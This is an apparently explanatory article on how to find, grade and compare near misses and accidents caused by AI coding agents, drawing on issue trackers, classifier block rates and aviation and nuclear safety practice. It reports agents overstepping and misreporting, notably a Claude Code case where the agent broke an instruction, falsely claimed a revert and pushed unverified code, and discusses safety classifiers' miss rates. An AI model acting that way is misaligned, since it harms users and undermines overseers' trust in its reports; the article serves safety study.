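Many coding agents have a public issue tracker, a web page where users report faults and developers discuss them. Outsiders can read the reports and ask follow-up questions. Of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study, 205 came from trackers on GitHub. The other 29%, which a search limited to GitHub would have missed, came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11).

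A survey can reach people who would never file a report. Sutter's *Poll* asked readers of his blog whether they had seen an AI agent do harm or had heard about it directly from someone who had. The poll is anonymous, which may encourage candor, but several people could report the same incident. It also asks about harm, so someone who stopped a deletion in time might answer no. A near-miss survey should go to a random sample of users and ask only about their own experience over a short period, such as the past month. It could then ask for details of the most recent event, which people are likely to remember best.

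Public incident databases draw heavily on news reports, and a deletion that a user prevented seldom makes the news. The AI Incident Database does accept near misses in principle, since its editors' guide defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a separate category in the database, "issues", for speculative harms that have not yet occurred. The place to look for near misses is therefore among the incidents, because an issue need not involve any event.

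Headlines can also wrongly attribute incidents to agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against their sources and verified 244. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

No single incident database is enough. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, for incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 16 in the first and 20 in the second, but only 6 appeared in both.

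### A procedure for public issue trackers

A search for words such as "deleted", "wiped" and "overwrote" mostly finds losses. To find near misses, a researcher should also search for words that suggest recovery ("restored", "backup", "rollback") or a narrow escape ("almost", "caught it", "would have"). The names of dangerous commands are useful too, because some users paste a command without describing it. The search should cover open and closed issues, and the researcher should save a dated copy of each one in case someone edits or removes it.

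She can test the search by reading a random sample of the issues it did not find. Wang and colleagues did this with the two incident databases. Of 280 records that their search had not selected, 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. This suggests that about 230 of the 2,775 unselected records belonged there (95% confidence interval roughly 150 to 330). Their final collection contained 695 incidents, so the search probably found about three-quarters of the relevant ones.

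An issue qualifies if it describes a particular near miss or accident, which excludes feature requests and general warnings. Accidents should stay in the collection at this stage, labeled separately, because a reporter may mention only later that she recovered everything in time. Like Zhong and colleagues, a near-miss collection should exclude reports in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action.

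Two reports can be duplicates because they involve the same fault or because they describe the same event. Developers usually mark issues as duplicates when they have the same fault, but a bug that deletes files for 50 people causes 50 events. Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that maintainers had tagged as duplicates, so their study may undercount people affected by common bugs. A near-miss collection should merge two reports only if they describe the same event, for example when a user posts about it on both GitHub and a forum. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compared sources, quotations, dates and titles to find such cases, and a person reviewed each proposed match.

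Next, the researcher asks the reporter for the original request, the exact tool call, the permission settings, and the model and product versions. She should also ask what the reporter did to recover, how long it took and what remained missing. She should ask within days, since the files and logs may soon expire. Session logs can contain passwords and customer data, so the reporter should remove anything sensitive and send them privately rather than paste them into the public issue.

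Each report then receives a grade for its evidence.

| Grade | What the reporter provides | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | A description in words | What the reporter believes happened |
| Screenshot | An image or a copied excerpt | The wording of a command or reply, but not what came before it |
| Full trace | The complete session, with tool calls, results and versions | What the agent did and in what order |

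Even a full trace may not prove that a recovery succeeded. To confirm it, the researcher needs evidence from the affected system, such as the repository's history or a record of the backup. Claims without further evidence can stay in the dataset, but researchers should report whether leaving them out changes any published result.

The last step is to separate the agent's errors from the user's. The researcher first checks whether the agent caused the event, since the editor or another program may be at fault, as in the Cursor bug that hid a user's unsaved work. She then compares the action with the user's request. Ezell and colleagues distinguish an agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request, from conditions around it, such as an unclear prompt or unnecessary access to tools. Both can contribute to the same event, so a form that records only one cause will lose information.

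Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to the problem in 168 of their 290 reports, the software around it in 218, and the user's review of its actions in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. If a user approves a dangerous command she never asked for, the agent has still made an error, and the report should record both that error and her approval as failures.

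### Two reports from the Claude Code tracker

Issue 9551 has "Agent Near-Disaster" in its title. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, Claude Code relied on a project file that was eight days out of date and wrongly concluded that a website's login system was broken. It proposed deleting working code to rebuild functions that already existed. The report quotes the agent's later admission that it would have broken a live system and "would have done it confidently".

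The report concerns a particular event and a probable harm, so it passes the first tests, but it is less clear what the agent did. If the agent issued a command to delete or overwrite the code and the developer refused, this was a near miss, and a fairly serious one if customers would have been unable to log in. If it only described a plan, the event belongs in a separate category for rejected plans. A full trace would show which of these happened and who stopped the agent, and the repository's history would show whether the code could have been restored easily. Until these records are checked, the best label is "undetermined", with the evidence graded as a claim.

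Issue 8549 describes an outage from which the service was recovered. A developer asked Claude to patch a live web service by adding new code, without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, Claude claimed to have reverted the change but had not. It also added a software library that the hosting service could not run, then pushed the code without having the developer verify it. The live service crashed and had to be restored with an emergency rollback.

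This report contains two episodes, because the agent took two actions. The configuration change broke the developer's instruction, and the claimed revert was only an apparent reversal. The change was a near miss if the developer repaired the file before it affected anyone, and an accident if it was the live service that failed to start. The crash caused by the library was an accident. The wording of the instruction allowed the agent to add a library, so the researcher also needs the original request to tell whether the developer had authorized the agent to push code to the live service.

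### What studies of these reports have found

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues concerned safety, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 of their 290 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. Wang and colleagues took 950 candidates from the two incident databases, read the linked sources and kept 695.

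The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly.

| Study | Sample | Agreement between coders | Destructive actions | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 issues | 0.93 on 30 issues and 1.00 on 39 | 24.5% | No separate category |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports | No figure in the description of the method | 39% were deletions, among 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks | No separate category, but recovery coded |
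| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 0.85 on 50 candidates, for inclusion only | Sorted by how the interaction failed, not by action | Excluded if no failure or harm occurred |

None of the three studies coded near misses separately. Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as one that permanently deletes something, so a deletion that the user reversed may not count. They also cite issue 9551 as an example of lost functionality, although the agent never carried out its plan. Their dataset therefore appears to mix some averted harms with real ones. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. Those candidates would be a good place to start looking for near misses.

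In Zhong and colleagues' study, 31% of the cases with a known outcome were easy to recover from, for instance with a single version-control command. Some of these were probably near misses, but the figure doesn't show whether recovery came before anyone was harmed.

The two percentages for destructive actions are hard to compare because Zhong and colleagues studied only misuse of files, which raises the share of deletions. Both studies draw heavily on reports about Claude Code, so they may include some of the same events. The coders in Al Hasan and Biswas's study agreed closely, which is encouraging, but they labelled small samples soon after training together on 100 issues.

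Kumar and colleagues offer a better model for storing near misses. Their registry has one field for whether a real party suffered a consequence and another for how the event came to light. It can therefore record a near miss in ordinary use as an event without harm and still distinguish it from a researcher's demonstration, which may also have harmed nobody. A company that sells agent safeguards hosts the registry, but others can use its method without relying on its counts.

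### Which events go unreported

Most people who stop an agent in time have little reason to write about it, so public trackers contain mainly serious events. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 issues, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, most reported incidents did no harm. The two scales differ, but the mixture of events in a tracker is clearly different from that in a hospital's reporting system.

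Other users don't report a problem because they don't notice it. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could judge the user's awareness, the affected user never learned of the problem. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved passwords or keys that an agent had leaked. The true share of unnoticed events is probably much higher, since events that nobody notices go unreported.

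Publicity about an incident can increase reporting even if the agents behave as before. Sutter began his poll while a post about an agent destroying a company's production data was spreading online, and readers who had just seen it may have been more likely to respond. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the number of problems recorded per month rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, the month of the Replit deletion. Publicity may not explain all of that rise, because Lemkin did not post about the deletion until July 18 and the number of people using coding agents may also have grown. A collector can record whether each report mentions a famous case and check whether an increase in reports fades after a few weeks.

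Programmers are heavily overrepresented because they use GitHub and know how to describe a software fault. The wholesaler's employee who cancelled her email would probably tell a colleague, if anyone. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that public repositories underrepresent events inside companies, because companies may resolve them internally. The results are therefore more informative about lost code than about wrong payments or misaddressed messages.

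How a vendor manages its issue tracker also affects the sample. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) studied only closed issues labelled as bugs, to ensure that each report had enough discussion or confirmation. Only 49% of all issues for OpenAI's Codex, 24% for Claude Code and 8% for Google's Gemini CLI met those criteria. The gap may reflect how each company labels and closes issues more than how often its product fails. A vendor could also close a report because nobody has replied, or move the discussion to a private support channel. Dated copies preserve the original report. The collector should also record the report's status, but should not treat "closed" as proof that the problem was minor or solved.

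Agents may write some of the reports. Issue 9551 contains the agent's account of its error. Issue 8549 refers to the developer in the third person ("User explicitly instructed"), which suggests that a model may have drafted it, although some people write bug reports that way. A report written by a model can be detailed but as unreliable as the Replit agent's account of its deletion. The collector should mark which passages a model wrote, ask users to describe what they saw in their own words, and check both accounts against the tool calls.

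### Flaw-report forms

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI system often have no obvious place to report it. Technologists, researchers and lawyers from 24 organizations have proposed a standard flaw report and protections for people who file one. Vendors would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and offer a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research. In return, researchers would avoid harming real users, protect private data and give the vendor a chance to fix the flaw before they publish it.

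These protections would help someone who tests whether an agent can be made to delete files. They would be less help to an employee whose agent nearly deletes her company's files, because she may worry more about her employer than about the vendor. To report the incident, she may need anonymity or her employer's permission, which the vendor's safe harbor doesn't provide.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most did not ask for the exact version of the system or how the user accessed it, which developers need to know to fix a problem. Four channels, including programs at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted only reports of vulnerabilities,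 so an accidental deletion with no attacker involved might not qualify. The study did not cover coding agents' public issue trackers or in-product feedback commands, where users of these agents are most likely to report.

Longpre and colleagues then built their own form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. It has 6 required fields and up to 30 in the longer version, and it shows only the questions relevant to the case. The reporter can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, so a near-miss dataset would still need an organization to receive them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads more people to report.

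FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but its first question is whether the flaw has already caused an incident of harm. For the wholesaler's cancelled email, the answer is no. The form would then presumably classify the report as a hazard or a vulnerability, both of which Longpre and colleagues define as sets of conditions that may lead to an incident. That classification could obscure the fact that an agent had queued a real message to 300 customers.

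One more question near the start would fix this: "Did the agent take or attempt an unwanted action that someone or something stopped or undid?" If the reporter answers yes, the form needs only a few follow-up questions:

- What did you ask the agent to do, and what did it do or try to do?
- What stopped or reversed the action, and how long after it began?
- What was restored, what is still missing, and did anyone outside see or rely on the change?
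- What would probably have happened otherwise?
- Can you provide a screenshot, a session log or a record from the affected system?

Each question should allow "I don't know" as an answer, an option that testers of early versions of FLARE-AI found missing. The form should also let users submit a report without evidence and add the evidence later, since someone who has just recovered her files may have only a minute to spare.

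## Turning near-miss counts into rates that can be compared

Suppose a vendor's reviewers confirm that its classifier blocked 500 near misses in 1 million tool calls in January and 900 in 3 million in February. The rate fell from 5 to 3 per 10,000 calls, which suggests that the agents are getting better, although the count alone would suggest that they are getting worse.

A change in the number of blocks may not reflect a change in the agents, because a block happens only if an agent attempts something dangerous and the classifier catches it. If the classifier caught 83% of dangerous attempts in January and 50% in February, the vendor can estimate the number of attempts in each month by dividing that month's blocks by the share caught.

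| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Confirmed blocks | 500 | 900 |
| Blocks per 10,000 calls | 5 | 3 |
| Share of dangerous attempts caught | 83% | 50% |
| Estimated dangerous attempts | about 600 | 1,800 |
| Dangerous attempts per 10,000 calls | about 6 | 6 |
| Attempts that got through per 10,000 calls | about 1 | 3 |

The agents attempted dangerous actions at the same rate in both months, but three times as many per call got past the classifier in February. A vendor that published only its block rate would report an improvement for February, even though its customers were in more danger that month.

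The share caught is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Chance variation in the 500 blocks would only shift January's block rate to between about 4.6 and 5.5 per 10,000. If the 83% came from a test on just 52 actions, as Anthropic's figure did, the true share could be from 70% to 91%, which would put January's rate of dangerous attempts between 5.5 and 7.1 per 10,000.

The share also changes whenever the vendor changes the classifier. After outside testers at Apollo Research attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The same drop in normal use would raise the number of blocks by about 6% even if agents behaved as before. One test run per case may also not be enough to measure the share, because a classifier might allow an action on some runs and block it on others. Cursor looked for such cases when it tested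 its classifier.

### Choosing the exposure

The vendor also has to decide what to divide by. In the table below, the agents work on longer tasks in February, so calls triple while sessions grow from 50,000 to 75,000 and users from 10,000 to 12,000. The agents attempt 8,000 irreversible actions in January, 60 of them dangerous, and 12,000 in February, 120 of them dangerous.

| Exposure | Dangerous attempts, January | Dangerous attempts, February | What the rate is good for |
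|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 per 10,000 | 6 per 10,000 | Comparing how often a single step goes wrong |
| Sessions | 1.2 per 100 | 2.4 per 100 | Deciding whether to give an agent a whole task |
| Users | 6 per 100 | 15 per 100 | Estimating how many mishaps a workforce will have |
| Irreversible actions | 75 per 10,000 | 100 per 10,000 | Comparing the actions nobody can undo |

All four rates are correct. Tool calls are the easiest exposure to count, but dividing by them lowers the rate for an agent that takes many small steps. An agent that opens 20 files one at a time will have a lower rate than one that opens them all with a single command, although it is no safer. Anthropic warns in its study of agent autonomy that sampling by tool call gives extra weight to work with many sequential calls, such as repeated file edits.

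Sessions are closer to what a customer cares about, but they vary widely in length. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Vendors also often can't tell which requests belong to the same session. Counting users avoids the need to group requests into sessions, but it gives someone who tries an agent once the same weight as someone who runs it all night.

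The number of irreversible actions is the best measure of exposure to serious harm, but these actions make up under 1% of calls in Anthropic's sample, so the rate will be based on few events. The count must include irreversible actions that a safeguard blocked. A company that divided blocked emails by sent emails would leave its near misses out of the exposure.

A block rate is also ambiguous unless the vendor says whether it divided blocks by all calls or only by those the classifier examined. Cursor reports that its classifier needs to review only a small share of agent actions, because lists of allowed commands and sandboxing cover many of the rest. If 5% of January's calls had reached the classifier, the same 500 blocks would give a rate of 5 per 10,000 total calls or 100 per 10,000 reviewed calls.

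Any of these rates can change because the work has changed, so it is safer to compare deletions with deletions, or coding with coding, than one company's total with another's. The kind of work also affects how many near misses people catch. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. A company that moved its agents to harder work might record fewer refusals simply because people were watching less of it.

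Small deployers may record no near misses in a month. If a company's agents make 1,000 calls without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 per 10,000, at 95% confidence. That is five times the January rate in the example, so a month with no near misses in so few calls is weak evidence that the company's agents are safer.

### Estimating what two sources missed

A vendor can test how many dangerous commands its classifier catches, but it has no similar test for mistakes that users notice and repair themselves. It can estimate the number of these mistakes by comparing two incomplete lists of them. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

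Say that users report 40 near misses in a month, reviewers of the logs find 120, and 30 events are on both lists. That makes 130 distinct events. The reviewers found 30 of the 40 events that users reported, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all near misses, the total is 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160. A formula that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951 corrects this estimate for small samples:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

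Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of events on both. The estimated total is 41 × 121 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 159 events, so about 29 events appear on neither list. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 135 to 183.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Near misses rarely satisfy this, because a deleted database is conspicuous to users and to reviewers alike while an overwritten note may escape both. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low, as in this example:

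| | Serious events | Minor events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Reported by users | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found in logs | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| On both lists | 28 | 2 | 30 |

The lists have the same totals as before, so the formula again gives 159, but the real number is 250. The sources are independent within each group, since reviewers found 80% of the serious events and 40% of the minor ones whether or not a user had reported them. Applying the formula to each group separately gives about 50 serious and 161 minor events, for a total of 211. This is closer to the real number, but the estimate for minor events depends on only two matches.

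The estimate can also be too high if the two lists tend to contain different events, because the overlap is then too small. Users report recoveries they made by hand, which the logs may lack, and logs contain blocks that users never noticed. Missed matches also reduce the overlap. If the vendor failed to recognize 5 of the 30 shared events because the report and the log had no common identifier, the estimate would rise from 159 to about 190.

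If all 40 user reports are already in the log, the formula gives 41 × 121 ÷ 41 − 1 = 120, which is the number of events already found in the log. The log could still be missing events, because reviewers may have found those 40 by starting from the users' complaints, or users and reviewers may both notice only the obvious cases. When OpenAI compared its monitor with employee reports, the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported. The formula would have returned the monitor's own count and given no information about events that both had missed.

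### Do near misses predict accidents?

Safety managers often credit Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, with the idea that small mishaps foreshadow large ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In many safety programs, people drew this ratio as a pyramid and inferred that reducing the events at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

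Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work decades later, could not find the records behind the ratio and noted that Heinrich's description of it changed between editions. The figure of 300 harmless accidents is particularly doubtful, because companies had little reason to record them. No single ratio could hold for every kind of accident, because contact with a high-voltage line is far more likely than a paper cut to cause a major injury.

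The inference about prevention is weaker still, because it holds only where minor and major events share causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistakenly treated its improving personal injury rate as a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions. Similarly, a vendor that stopped its agents from overwriting drafts might cut its near misses by 90% without changing the chance that one of them deletes a production database.

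Near misses can provide evidence about accidents if someone works out how close each one came to being an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, in response to a recommendation made before the accident. A precursor is an event or condition that could have led to severe reactor core damage if more had gone wrong.

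The NRC uses two measures. When something disrupts a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disruption and any equipment that failed with it. When equipment is broken but has not yet been needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage during the time it lasted. The basic threshold for a precursor is one in a million, though some plants have a higher threshold for disruptions.

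Analysts class few reported events as precursors. In 2024, nuclear plant operators filed 165 event reports. Analysts set aside 141 after a first reading, studied the other 24 and classed 9 of those as precursors, according to Hunter's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). They added a tenth precursor from an inspection.

The results can differ sharply from what the damage suggests. At the Waterford plant, a transformer failed and burned for 41 minutes, and the reactor shut down. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. At FitzPatrick, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency generator, which was a precursor because the fault had lasted 195 days. A short duration reduced the risk at Watts Bar, where an operator closed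 the wrong valve and disabled a cooling system while its twin was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve after four minutes, and inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance.

A simple count of precursors would therefore be a poor guide to risk. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter reports the number of precursors per year alongside an index that adds up their risk. Neither had a statistically significant trend over the decade.

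The number of these events doesn't fall steadily as severity rises, either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* covers 262 precursors between 1969 and 2005. Only 25 fell in the mildest band, between one in a million and one in 100,000, while 140 fell between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. One possible reason is that analysts were more likely to pick out the serious events, which would distort any ratio calculated from the counts.

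### Weighing an agent's near misses

A company could treat its agents' near misses in the same way. For each event, it would assign a failure probability of 1 to every safeguard that failed, keep the usual failure probability for every safeguard that worked or was not used, and multiply these probabilities together.

For example, an agent might try to delete a customer database protected by a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions, server permissions that fail to stop 10%, and a backup that fails 5% of the time. If the classifier blocks the command, the probability that such an event would end in permanent loss is 0.17 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00085, or about 1 in 1,200. If the classifier and the server both let the command through, and engineers restore the backup before anyone notices, the probability is 1 × 1 × 0.05, or 1 in 20. Both events are near misses, but the restored deletion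 carried almost 60 times the risk.

A company can add the probabilities and divide the total by exposure. A hundred blocked deletions and one restored deletion come to 0.085 + 0.05 = 0.135 expected losses, and the restored deletion accounts for more than a third of that. To include lesser harms, the company can multiply each probability by the size of the harm before adding.

The multiplication assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the agent is working through an administrator's account that can also delete backups, neither the server nor the backup offers any protection. The probability for the blocked command is then 17%, 200 times the first estimate. An analyst should check whether the safeguards share passwords, accounts or mistaken assumptions before multiplying their failure probabilities.

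Companies also lack much of the data that nuclear analysts have. Few vendors publish miss rates, and a new model or classifier can make last month's figure obsolete. It therefore makes sense to place each event in a broad band, such as "about 1 in 10" or "about 1 in 1,000". The National Academy of Engineering notes that the NRC designed its program mainly to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, not from individual ones. For AI agents, the approach is likewise better suited to a vendor studying all its customers than to ranking small deployers, whose totals could depend on one lucky restore.

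### People who take near misses as proof of safety

A near-miss record helps as a warning only if people treat it as one. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure, even though only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

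In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so correcting that estimate may not change their decision. Later work by the same researchers and Matthew Cronin found a similar pattern with natural hazards. According to Newswise, both the public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

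How people interpret a near miss affects the risks they take afterwards. AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, explains the researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which people see a danger averted, and "vulnerable" ones, in which they see a disaster that only luck prevented. The wholesaler's email to 300 customers could be either. A manager might say that the one-minute delay worked as intended, or that the employee happened to be looking at her screen 20 seconds before every customer's discount would have gone out. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks.

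In these experiments, participants judged projects and storms, not software, and the good outcomes depended on chance. The results apply most directly to an agent's lucky escapes. When a classifier blocks a deletion, the safeguard has worked, and a manager has some reason to be pleased. But a log of blocks contains no misses, so it can't show how often the safeguard fails. In the February example, the log would contain the 900 blocked actions and none of the 900 dangerous actions that got through. Publishing both numbers together makes it much harder to mistake the blocks for proof of safety.

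What managers emphasize can also change the count. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of its projects. If a company's near-miss rate rises after a safety campaign, the reason may be that staff now report narrow escapes they used to record as successes.

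### Comparing auto mode with manual approval

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode in Claude Code is a useful test of how far a published rate can be trusted. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, using the company's scales for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 is the level of deleting production data. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

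The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they aren't accident rates for ordinary use. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode, there would be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 24 with auto mode. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 and 72, and auto mode would have the worse record. Anthropic's account of the comparison doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Those shares could differ if, for example, a block by auto mode prompted a flag, which would add many harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its percentage.

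The article also omits the number of flagged sessions. If each group had 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 3.9 percentage points would be about 2 to 6 points, but if each had 100, the gap could be due to chance.

All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code may be less likely to agree and may have more production databases to damage, so the result may not hold for them.

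Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. Those who chose it may have had more experience, clearer instructions or less dangerous work. In Anthropic's earlier study of a different setting, experience and choice of mode were related. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions.

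People using "manual approval" did not always read each command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules would let an agent run almost any program. The comparison includes people's actual habits, so it is relevant to choosing a default. It can't show how auto mode compares with a person who reads every prompt carefully.

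The grader's mistakes could hide or create a difference. Suppose it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both groups and made no other errors. The true shares would then be about 4.4% for manual sessions and 0.4% for auto mode sessions, an even larger advantage for auto mode. If instead it made this mistake in 4% of harmless manual sessions and in no auto mode sessions, the true share would be 2.4% in both. The second case is possible if the grader could tell from the transcript which mode the user had chosen. People could check by removing signs of the mode from a random sample of transcripts from each group and grading them.

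Among flagged sessions from these accounts, a model found serious unrequested harm less often under auto mode, but this comparison does not establish that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of causation because the testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands, although the setting was artificial. The two results agree and have different weaknesses, which makes it more plausible that auto mode is safer than typical manual use. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning new users a default mode and comparing all their sessions, flagged or not.

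### What a published rate needs

Another company should be able to tell from a published rate whether its own figure measures the same thing. The examples below describe the vendor's January figures and include invented details that the calculation above did not need.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Event counted | Episodes in which the classifier blocked an unauthorized action that would probably have caused harm |
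| Count and exposure | 500 episodes in 1,000,000 tool calls, including calls the classifier did not examine |
| Period and versions | January 1 to 31, with the model, product, classifier and rules in use |
| Coverage | Coding agents only, excluding customers whose logs the vendor does not keep |
| Selection and review | Two people reviewed every blocked episode without knowing the verdict and left 60 undetermined |
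| Share caught | 83%, from a test on 52 past actions, with a 95% interval of 70% to 91% |
| Severity | 20 serious, 130 moderate and 350 minor, with 45 involving irreversible actions |

If the vendor reviewed only a sample, it should also give the sample's size and the confidence interval of its estimate. A vendor that doesn't know what share of dangerous actions its classifier catches can still publish the other details, but it should call the result "confirmed blocks per 10,000 calls", not the rate at which its agents attempt such actions.

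## Sharing anonymized near-miss reports between companies

Other companies can learn from a rate how often agents go wrong, but to prevent the same mistake they need to know how it happened. US airlines had no way to share this information in 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Six weeks later, on December 1, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the way to Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

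The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, launched a voluntary reporting program the following April. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), often cited as a model by people who want companies to share reports about AI agents.

### How the aviation system works

Anyone can report an actual or potential safety problem, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Even undramatic events can be reported. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes a report that its author, a private pilot, filed after briefly entering the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so the pilot heard a clearance to enter when the controller had said to stay out.

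The reports go to NASA, which doesn't license pilots and can't punish them. Within months of starting the program, the FAA decided that it would learn more if someone else received the reports, and it signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975.

Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, and if so sends it to the responsible agencies with the name still attached. For any other report, NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete details from the text that could identify people or companies, according to slides from NASA (2021). The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

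Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using a report to penalize anyone, unless it describes a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same event from another source, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
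- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip provides that proof. It protects only the person named on it, so a captain can't report on behalf of the first officer (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*). NASA also prefers separate reports because several accounts of an event give a fuller picture. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it does not prevent private lawsuits.

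If a report contains an urgent warning, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly sends it to the FAA and others who can act on it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, periodic studies and a searchable database. An airline can learn that pilots keep misreading a particular chart without finding out who they are.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database can't show how often a given kind of event happens. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, and several people may report the same one. The waiver of penalties also attracts reports from people who fear punishment, so rule violations are probably overrepresented compared with problems that nobody could be punished for. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that people have often treated the data as statistically valid when it is not. If reports about a runway double in a year, pilots may be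 making more mistakes there, or more of them may be filing reports because they read about the runway in the ASRS newsletter.

### Legal privilege for hospital reports

A hospital that records its errors risks lawsuits from patients more than the suspension of its license. Congress addressed the risk of lawsuits in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital can voluntarily send reports of errors, near misses and unsafe conditions to a patient safety organization, a body that the federal government lists for this purpose. The organization analyzes reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar events.

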